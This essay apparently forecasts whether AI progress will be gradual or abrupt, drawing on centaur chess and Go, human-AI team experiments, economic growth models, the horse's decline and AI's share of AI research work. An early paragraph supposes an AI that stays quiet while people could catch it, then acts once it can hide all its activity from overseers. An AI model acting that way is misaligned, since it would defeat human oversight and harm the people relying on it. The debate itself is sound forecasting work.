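Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 fissions. If each one causes 0.99 more, the reaction has practically died out after a thousand rounds. If each one causes 1.01 more, there are about 21 million fissions in the thousandth round. The two piles are almost identical, so someone who looked only at their parts would have no reason to expect such different results.

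Yudkowsky thought intelligence might have thresholds like this. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people, but they can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious, because people would catch it if it did, while one that could hide everything might act at once. He expected economic growth to stay close to its usual rate until the world ended abruptly.

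Christiano had already answered the example of chimpanzees by arguing that evolution was not selecting them for usefulness, so we can learn little from them about what happens when companies spend heavily on making AI useful. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He held that human evolution shows that a fairly small change in design can greatly increase general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

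*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* mostly agrees with Christiano. It argues that technologies usually improve gradually because they consist of many smaller inventions, and a product missing one or two of them often still works fairly well. Guns improved this way over centuries. Aircraft arrived more suddenly, in part because few people were working on them. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction can't happen until several conditions are met. Many people now work on AI, so a sudden jump would need a threshold more like the one for a chain reaction.

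Events since 2021 partly support each man. As Christiano expected, companies have released a long series of AI systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. These systems already help with AI research, so machines won't go from no self-improvement to rapid self-improvement in one step. But world economic growth has stayed near its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected. None of this rules out a threshold that AI has yet to reach.

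The nuclear pile is also a less discouraging example than it first appears, because its builders knew they were close to the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction even though the pile had produced almost no useful power. As a pile approaches that threshold, each starting fission leads to a larger total number of fissions before the reaction dies out. The total is about 10 when each fission causes 0.9 more, 100 when it causes 0.99, and 1,000 when it causes 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured the neutrons as they added each layer, and used the measurements to predict when the pile would become self-sustaining.

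The nearest equivalent for AI is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that better AI speeds up AI research, but not yet by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They had to rely on engineers' own reports of how much faster they were working, whereas Fermi could count neutrons. The acceleration could therefore become self-sustaining before anyone has measured it well enough to be sure.

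## What happened to human-machine teams in fields where machines overtook people?

Forecasters have to guess how long people and AI will work better together than either does alone. In chess, the whole transition has already happened, and the players left good records of it.

### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

Computers helped chess players long before they could beat the best ones. In 1987, two years after becoming world champion, Garry Kasparov spent two days studying eight German opponents with an early version of the ChessBase database. He won the match 7–1, as The New Atlantis recounts.

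IBM's computer Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997. According to *Man vs Machine* on Kasparov's website, IBM's programmers and chess experts could reprogram the machine between games in the second match. Kasparov was therefore playing against a team of people and a computer, although people remember the match as a machine's victory over the best human player. Many top players also thought he had simply collapsed in the last game. *Humans Are No Match For Computers In Chess World* (Lyman, 2008) dates the machines' clear superiority to 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

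After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov this way in León, Spain. By Kasparov's account, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but with them the match ended 3–3. He was better than Topalov at calculating tactics, but the computers did that for both players.

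The most famous result came from a 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess, where players could team up with any people and computers they liked. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. They beat teams of strong grandmasters despite having ratings of 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Neither of the chess supercomputer Hydra's two entries reached the final stages. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, only the larger one, which had some human help, had a chance of qualifying.

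Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player with a good method for working with a computer could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who also used one but had a worse method. Many people have since applied this lesson to work in general. One tournament is limited evidence for such a broad lesson, but human-machine teams, which people called "centaurs", also did well in later freestyle events.

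### When the human partner stopped helping

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, used a later chess program, Stockfish 4, to compare the quality of moves in 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choices. They did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked performances by the average size of the mistakes. Both measures treat Stockfish's evaluations as correct, so a player gets no credit for seeing something that Stockfish missed.

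Machines were already doing well alone in some of these tournaments. A 32-processor computer with no human partner came first in the main stage of the June 2007 event, ahead of more than a hundred others, according to *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007).

The best figures come from a 2014 tournament that Arno Nickel also directed. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59 of their 96 games against chess engines, which gave them 56 per cent of the points.

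That overstates their advantage a little, because they played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black. At those rates, they would have taken about 54 per cent of the points if they had played each colour equally often, and an edge that small over 96 games could be luck.

Better hardware also seems to have compensated for not having a human partner. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine on unusually powerful computers, and it scored 15–15 against centaurs, whereas centaurs scored 58 per cent against all the other engines. The private engine may have had better software too, so we can't be sure whether the hardware or the software made the difference.

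The human partners could still help by comparing engines that disagreed, deciding which positions needed a longer look, and preparing openings for particular opponents. Engines playing automatically were predictable, and *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, one of the leading players, prepared for one after seeing how another player had beaten it. But people took time to operate the software, while an engine playing alone could keep calculating. They also typed in wrong moves and misread the analysis. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, attributes much of the final ranking to a small number of human errors and missed games. Anyone who beat the weaker entrants often enough could finish near the top.

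Later that year, the organisers of another match wanted to test whether people still added anything to engines. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, used an old version of the Rybka engine on a 2008 laptop against Stockfish on a much faster computer. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* puts his engine about 200 rating points below Stockfish. An engine that much weaker would score about 24 per cent of the points on average if it played alone. Nakamura lost, so his help didn't make up the difference. A fairer test would have given both sides the same engine and computer.

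By 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written a book partly inspired by freestyle chess, thought the human role had ended years before. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that the person had mostly been useful for choosing between programs that gave conflicting advice. Modern engines again differ enough for this choice to matter, but a program now makes it.

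### Correspondence chess

People remained useful to human-machine teams for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, so a human's slowness matters little.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that the engines the public could buy in 1996 were too weak to influence play much. He won that year's North American Invitational with nine more wins than losses. As late as 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a move he had prepared before the game. Other players and their engines had overlooked it because at first glance it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards thought of the move himself and used a computer to confirm that it worked.

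After that, winning became very difficult. Edwards took the world title with two wins and no losses, but one win came from an opponent's clerical error. A commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the other came from an opponent's withdrawal. Edwards's best attempt to win by skill was a 119-move game that ended in a draw. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring until his opponent advanced a pawn, a plan that reached too far ahead for engines to calculate. He then had to abandon the next step because it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw.

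About 98 per cent of games in many correspondence chess tournaments now end in draws, according to Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025). Organisers have started testing a new scoring system that gives extra credit for a draw with more pieces left on the board.

Despite all these draws, the human partners might still be finding slightly better moves. A well-played game of chess is probably a draw, and a player can't win if the opponent makes no serious mistakes, so better moves might no longer change any results. To find out whether the humans contribute, somebody would have to give Edwards and a novice the same engine and the same computer, and have the novice copy the engine's moves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed almost exactly this test, and nobody there knew of anyone who had tried it.

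The rules of correspondence chess still require players to decide their own moves, even if they always follow the engine's suggestions. A person can therefore stay formally in charge long after becoming unnecessary, so it is hard to tell when a mixed human-machine period ended by looking at who has the final say.

### How long the mixed period lasted

If engines were too weak to help correspondence players much in 1996, the mixed period in chess probably began around then. At tournament speeds it lasted about 11 years if we count to 2007, when a machine came first, or about 18 if we count to 2014, when centaurs had a small lead. In correspondence chess it lasted roughly 25 years, until around 2020. These periods are longer than Davidson's three years for cognitive work and close to Krier's ten to twenty for the whole economy. However, they come from a single game, in which a player who makes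 a mistake loses at most a prize.

People leaving the teams doesn't seem to have caused a jump in playing strength. An engine alone was already nearly as good as a centaur by then, so removing the person could change little. This supports Tyler's expectation that the last people would drop out without a sudden break.

The engines used in correspondence chess jumped in ability near the end of the mixed period. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, while keeping the program's fast search. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes the gains as large, and Edwards blames neural networks for the sudden difficulty of winning. The jump helped end the mixed period, whereas many people expect the mixed period to end before such a jump.

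In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess by playing against itself. It started with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. Earlier programs depended on chess knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky expected this kind of speed once human thinking no longer set the pace.

People designed AlphaZero's learning method, and people still develop Stockfish. Becoming better at chess doesn't make an engine better at designing engines. Chess therefore shows how a partnership can end when a machine becomes better at a task, but not whether machines that improve machines would set off an intelligence explosion.

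### Go players improved after they lost

Go had a much shorter period, if any, in which people and machines could form useful partnerships. In 2013 the best programs still needed a head start of about four stones against professional players. Three years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one.

People did learn from the machines afterwards. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to compare 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves the program would have chosen. The quality of human play had hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and those new moves were more often good.

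Shin and colleagues found that memorising the program's openings could not explain all of the players' improvement. In a review of this research, *Computers and chess masters* reports that professional players doing military service in South Korea, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did. Younger players gained more than older ones.

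AI had a smaller effect on openings. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined about 118,000 games between people over four centuries and found only a modest, short-lived disruption after AI arrived. A surge of new openings in the early twentieth century stands out more. This is compatible with the finding that people play better, since someone can open a game in the usual way and still improve their later moves.

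Go fits part of the joint-system view well. Machines added to the culture that players learn from, and players got better without any change in their brains. But people did not regain a useful role in producing the best possible game. A player can improve every year and still matter less to the best play if the machine is already ahead.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Chess players chose to work with engines and had years to learn how. Researchers have also studied people working with AI in controlled experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews.

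They compared each team with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. This is a harder test than comparing the team only with the people, and it is the right one for a mixed period, in which the team has to outperform both. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, so that they could average results from different tasks.

| Team compared with | Average difference |
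|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams fell short of that standard in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed list of options. They beat it on average in creation tasks, such as writing or making images, but this finding rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

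The difference between the last two rows matters most here. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the team 90 per cent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone managed only 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. By overruling the AI, people lost more correct answers than they gained, a net loss of about four per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

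If this holds elsewhere, a mixed period tends to end soon after machines overtake people, unless the team changes how it works. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Those teams did slightly better than either alone, but with so few results this could be chance.

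The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis leaves out jobs that neither people nor AI can do alone, such as modern chip design. So the average loss of 0.23 is not a reliable measure of how human-machine teams perform in general.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 improves doctors' diagnostic reasoning. They gave 50 American physicians written descriptions of difficult cases and randomly chose half to use GPT-4 along with their usual reference material. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others had 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with prompts the researchers had written carefully, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

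Like the people judging hotel reviews, these doctors got almost no benefit from a machine that was better at the task than they were. Part of the explanation may be that they had no training in how to use GPT-4, while the researchers prompted it carefully when it worked alone.

In another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), some of the same researchers asked 92 doctors what should happen next in a patient's treatment. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points. This time doctors using GPT-4 did no worse than GPT-4 alone, though they didn't clearly improve on its answers.

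Both trials used written cases, so nobody had to examine a patient, notice that she was frightened, or get her to mention an embarrassing symptom. They also used a model from 2023. Newer models are much stronger, so doctors would probably find it harder to add anything to the written part of the job.

### How far games can stand for the rest of development

Edwards thinks that what happened to correspondence chess will soon happen to accountants, doctors and lawyers. An exchange in *Gwern about centaurs* includes the objection that we can't generalise to all human work from games where players see everything and have a limited set of moves. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that Kasparov and Cowen had been willing to generalise from chess while human-machine teams were winning.

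Chess is still a limited guide to other fields, though the complaint about Kasparov and Cowen is fair. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, and AlphaZero could learn it in a day because a computer can play millions of practice games without any data from the outside world. A program that designs a new battery may have to wait months to find out whether the battery lasts, and somebody has to decide whether a longer life is worth a higher price.

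Mathematics is an intermediate case. In July 2025, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The systems wrote the proofs without human help, but people set the problems and marked the answers. The competition's own markers graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its proofs.

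In research, mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth solving. If someone translates a proof into a formal language, software can verify every step. Someone must still check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem will also pass.

Much of technological development includes tasks that, like chess, can be scored. The program that designed circuits for Nvidia's H100 could practise against a score, but it had no score for deciding what sort of chip people would want to buy. Chess is a reasonable guide to what happens to people who do the scored tasks, but a poor guide to how long it will take before machines can do the rest.

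## Did earlier changes in what does the work break the trend of progress?

Chess and Go are single activities, but twice in history something new took over much of the work across the whole economy. Farming replaced foraging as the main source of food, and engines later replaced muscle, wind and water as the main source of power. Smooth growth through both changes would support Tyler's expectation that machines can take over without a sudden break, while a jump to a new growth rate each time would give the phase view two precedents.

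### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued for distinct regimes of growth. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes. Within each mode, the economy's doubling time is roughly constant. For most of the two million years, "output" means little more than population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

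Hanson's fit also includes a parameter for how abruptly each mode gives way to the next. The last column below, calculated from that parameter, shows how long the growth rate takes to go from 10% to 90% of the way to its new level.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger part | Length of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | Before the data begin | Unknown |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 2,400 years |
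| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 430 years |

The date of 2020 is the midpoint of a transition that began around 1800. Farming took over more abruptly than industry did, relative to its own doubling time. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farm tools, for example, freed workers for the factories.

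A new mode can raise total growth sharply even if nothing in the economy changes suddenly. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every two years, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. After 7 years, the new sector is 1 per cent of the economy and total growth is 3.4 per cent, a rise too small to notice among the usual ups and downs. Total growth reaches about 7 per cent after 15 years and about 23 per cent after 22 years, although both parts of the economy have grown at constant rates throughout.

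Hanson looked for something that had grown this way before the Industrial Revolution became obvious, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy was doubling about once a century. But he notes that fast-growing activities almost always slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy, so rapid growth in one sector is a poor forecast by itself.

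In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that if the next transition resembles the last two, the world economy would eventually double every week to every month. He thought the most likely cause was machines that can do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

Hanson also gave a reason why machines might not take over tasks at the steady pace Tyler expects. He pictured human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. If many tasks lie on a plateau at nearly the same height, a small rise floods them all. Such a plateau is plausible for software copies of human brains, which he had in mind, since they would be about as good as people at most things. It is less plausible for the AI systems companies have built, which are far better at some tasks than at others.

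### One accelerating curve

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a simpler account, in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. On this account, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, without separate modes. *Historical economic growth trends*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds roughly this pattern in the data that Hanson adapted.

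Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a version of the idea that comes down to

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, the growth rate rises as output grows. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. He also allows for random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

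Because each doubling takes less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and got Friday 13 November 2026, now weeks away. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 per cent a year. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could either speed up greatly, perhaps because of AI, or collapse.

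When Roodman plots output on suitable scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations" around a straight line. This looks like Tyler's single, accelerating trend. But that trend ends in an explosion, so the future may not be calm even if history has followed one smooth curve.

It is hard to choose between the two models by how well they fit the data. In Hanson's test, a single accelerating curve had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for his three modes, but his model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. Roodman's model underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of an economy as large as the one in 1820.

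Both models also overpredict recent growth. In Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 per cent a year. Hanson's three modes imply a doubling in about 13 years. Without random shocks, Roodman's curve can reach infinity in 2047 only if growth was already about 6.5 per cent in 2019. The recent output figures are the most reliable in the series, so this shared error is a serious problem.

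An Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth offers an explanation for why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate for the past 150 years. For thousands of years, higher output led to more people, and more people led to higher output. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates fell even as countries got richer, which broke this loop.

If machines could do people's work, firms could use extra output to build more workers, so growth in output would again expand the workforce and lead to further growth. A machine phase would then break with the steady growth of the last 150 years and return to the older, accelerating trend. Whether that counts as a discontinuity in rate depends on which of the two trends we compare it with.

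### How reliable are the early figures?

There are no measurements of world output from 5000 BC, and Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this was part of a much older acceleration. A single transition from slow to fast growth would fit the evidence at least as well.

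Even a small error in guessing the populations of the Roman Empire and Han China can change whether growth appears to have been speeding up before 1500. If the world had 200 million people in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population was doubling about every 1,300 years. If it had 300 million in AD 1, the doubling time was about 2,600 years.

Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about gradual take-off, replied to Garfinkel in the comments. He accepted that the figures from AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. The better data after 1500 show growth rising over several centuries, and he said three exponentials fit that pattern terribly. He also objected to rejecting the old population figures as guesswork while accepting the traditional story of separate revolutions, which is partly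 guesswork too.

Christiano saw a good reason to expect a jump when farming began. A society's food is what it finds plus what it grows, and the amount it grows can increase much faster once people start planting. He saw no equally simple reason for a jump in the eighteenth century. Garfinkel pointed to many differences between farming and industrial economies, such as fossil fuels, organised research and faster transport. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something makes them all happen together.

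Other researchers find several smaller steps. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. He also found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reached the same view of growth between steps using data from many countries. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. On this account, the growth rate tends to fall until something raises the yearly amount again. This pattern fits neither Hanson's constant modes nor one smooth acceleration.

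Growth data alone are therefore not enough to determine whether history has regimes. But they show that the growth rate isn't fixed, and that one or two centuries of steady growth are weak evidence that the same rate will continue.

### The Industrial Revolution

We know much more about the Industrial Revolution. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. The historian John Kanefsky estimates that steam supplied about 35,000 horsepower in Britain in 1800, less than a third as much as water did, and caught up with water only around 1830.

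British growth also rose slowly. Historians once thought that output grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised this to about 2 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent before 1780. They explained that cotton and iron had grown very quickly but made up a small part of the economy. The population was also growing quickly, so output per person rose by only about half a per cent a year. At that rate, average income would rise by about a fifth over a forty-year working life.

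A participant in the online discussion *Phase transitions and AGI* makes a related objection to treating the revolution as a separate phase, arguing that incomes in parts of Europe had been rising for centuries beforehand and that no single cause marks a clear beginning the way farming does.

Yet a comparison of 1700 with 1900 makes a break with the past hard to deny. Under farming, world output took about 900 years to double, and it now doubles in about twenty. The shift to industry looks gradual over a few decades, like a break over a few centuries, and like part of a smooth curve over ten thousand years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes this point about graphs of world output, which can be called continuous because one curve fits them, or discontinuous because industry seems to appear suddenly after millennia of slow growth.

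The right timescale depends on what we want to know. A historian comparing civilisations can treat two hundred years as a short period, but a British handloom weaver in the 1820s needed to know whether his trade would last until he retired, and for most weavers it didn't.

In *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson instead compares the length of each transition with the time the economy had previously taken to double. He estimates that both past transitions took at most a quarter of that time. The economy doubled every 900 years before the change from farming to industry, so that transition took at most 225 years. By his estimate the economy now doubles in about 15 years, and he expects the next transition to take about five. Someone can therefore agree with Crafts and Harley that the Industrial Revolution was slow and still expect the next transition to take only a few years.

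This depends on transitions getting shorter in proportion to doubling times, and two past cases are too few to show that they do. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, because every new age has to begin with the tools of the old one. Farming spread at about a kilometre a year because farmers had to carry it on foot, and firms are adopting AI only as fast as people can reorganise their work. That seems right for the early part of a transition, but it applies less to the later part, when AI systems might do the reorganising.

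### The working horse

The Industrial Revolution also shows what can happen to a living part of a working system. These rounded counts of horses and mules in the United States come from the census and the Department of Agriculture, and mostly cover farm animals.

| Year | Horses and mules |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4 million |
| 1900 | 22 million |
| 1915 | 26 million |
| 1930 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 14 million |
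| 1950 | 8 million |
| 1960 | 3 million |

Steam engines created more work for horses instead of replacing them. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1915, while railways spread across the country. Trains could carry wheat a thousand miles, but horses still had to haul it to the station, and steam engines were too heavy for most work in the fields. Horses and steam engines complemented each other for about 85 years if we count from the first American railways around 1830, or about two centuries if we count from Newcomen's engine.

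Petrol engines ended the growth in demand for horses, because lorries and tractors could do the short trips and the ploughing. The number of horses and mules fell by nearly half between 1915 and 1940, and the remaining number fell by almost four-fifths by 1960. A horse breeder in 1915 could have correctly pointed out that two centuries of better engines had only increased the demand for horses, but that record would have been almost no help in predicting the next 45 years.

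Horses also lost most but not all of their work. Crawford points out that machines still can't do every job horses do. But the remaining jobs, such as herding cattle on rough ground or carrying tourists, employ few horses.

The decline of the horse did not cause an obvious break in growth. According to Roodman, American income per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. This supports Tyler's view that a component can drop out while progress stays on trend. But horses supplied power, and people designed the engines before and after horses were replaced. Replacing horses with tractors did not make the next tractor much faster to invent, but replacing engineers with AI might speed up invention, and the intelligence explosion depends on that speed-up.

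The comparison between horses and people fails in other ways too. Owners decided how many horses to breed, so when demand fell, the number of horses soon fell as well. Unlike horses, people can retrain for office work, own shares in the companies that make the machines, and vote to tax the fuel the machines use. People are also the customers that most of the economy exists to serve.

The comparison with horses does hold in part. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it became too low to pay for their feed. Being able to do useful work did not guarantee them a living. People are better protected mainly because they have property and political rights, which don't follow automatically from being productive.

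### How often technologies jump

Growth figures combine thousands of technologies, so a sudden advance in one of them could go unnoticed in the total. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* therefore looked at technologies separately. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 250 metres, that would be a jump of 50 years. AI Impacts classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large.

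The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one jump equal to 10 or more years of progress in 20 of them, and a large jump in 15. The argon flash, for example, advanced the intensity of the strongest artificial light by roughly a thousand years of progress. But penicillin, one of the most important drugs discovered, did not cause even a ten-year jump in the trend in US syphilis deaths.

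Many of the jumps interrupted trends that were already unclear. Grace (2020), summarising AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and five that clearly brought between 10 and 100 years. Another 48 were less clear. She warned that much of the data was somewhat unreliable and that the method involved many judgments.

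The figure of 15 in 38 overstates the chance that a new technology will make a large jump, because the researchers chose cases that already looked as if they might be discontinuous and followed many of them for a long time. If the trends covered an average of 200 years each (an invented figure), ten clear large jumps would be about one for every 760 years of a trend, or a chance of about 1.3 per cent in any given decade. A large jump in AI would therefore have precedents, but we need a specific reason to expect one soon. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that such reasons are usually physical, such as a switch to a completely different way of travelling or sending messages.

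The definition also makes jumps harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a trend was growing by 1 per cent a year, a sudden doubling equals about 70 years of progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI training doubles about every nine months, so a sudden doubling would equal only nine months of progress. A jump of ten years would require training to become about 10,000 times more efficient at once. AI could therefore change the world enormously without producing what AI Impacts would call a discontinuity.

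A jump in the level of a technology is different from a lasting change in its speed of improvement. After a record-breaking bridge, engineers may go back to adding a few metres a year to the record. Good expected a lasting change in speed, with each improved machine making the next improvement come sooner. The survey is therefore more useful for judging whether one company's AI might suddenly pull far ahead than whether AI research will keep accelerating.

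## What has AI's growing part in AI research changed so far?

The acceleration that Good expected should show first in AI research. Since early 2025, AI systems at some leading companies have gone from writing hardly any of the code to writing most of it, but progress has not sped up to match. An outside assessment found that one company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while the best results across the field have stayed close to their earlier trend.

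### Who writes the code

The best-known figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase by May 2026. The share was a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and edit code. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the company put the share at over 90 per cent for September in documents for its stock market listing.

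Anthropic calculates the May figure by counting the lines that its records attribute to Claude. The records have gaps, and some of the other lines come from older automatic tools, so people probably typed less than the remaining fifth. But typing is a poor measure of who did the work. An engineer who describes a feature in two sentences and gets back 500 lines of code counts as contributing nothing, just as most programmers would if we counted only who wrote the machine code, because compilers generate almost all of it.

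The typical Anthropic engineer also added 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the listing documents, the multiple was more than 45 in the third quarter. The company may have calculated the two figures differently, but if they are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. There is no sign that Anthropic's models improved five times as fast that summer as they had in the spring. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

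Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have put an engineer on them for that long, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

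### Research that Claude "leads"

Counting code also leaves out decisions about what to build. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that tries to cover all of its AI research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises.

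Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a slightly different starting point of 1 per cent in March.

Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages. The word "leads" is also stronger than the definition justifies. If an employee did most of a task after a short instruction from a manager who monitored the result, few people would say the employee led the work.

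In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal, according to Fortune (2026), is a system that can choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

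OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but they are not ready to run research on their own.

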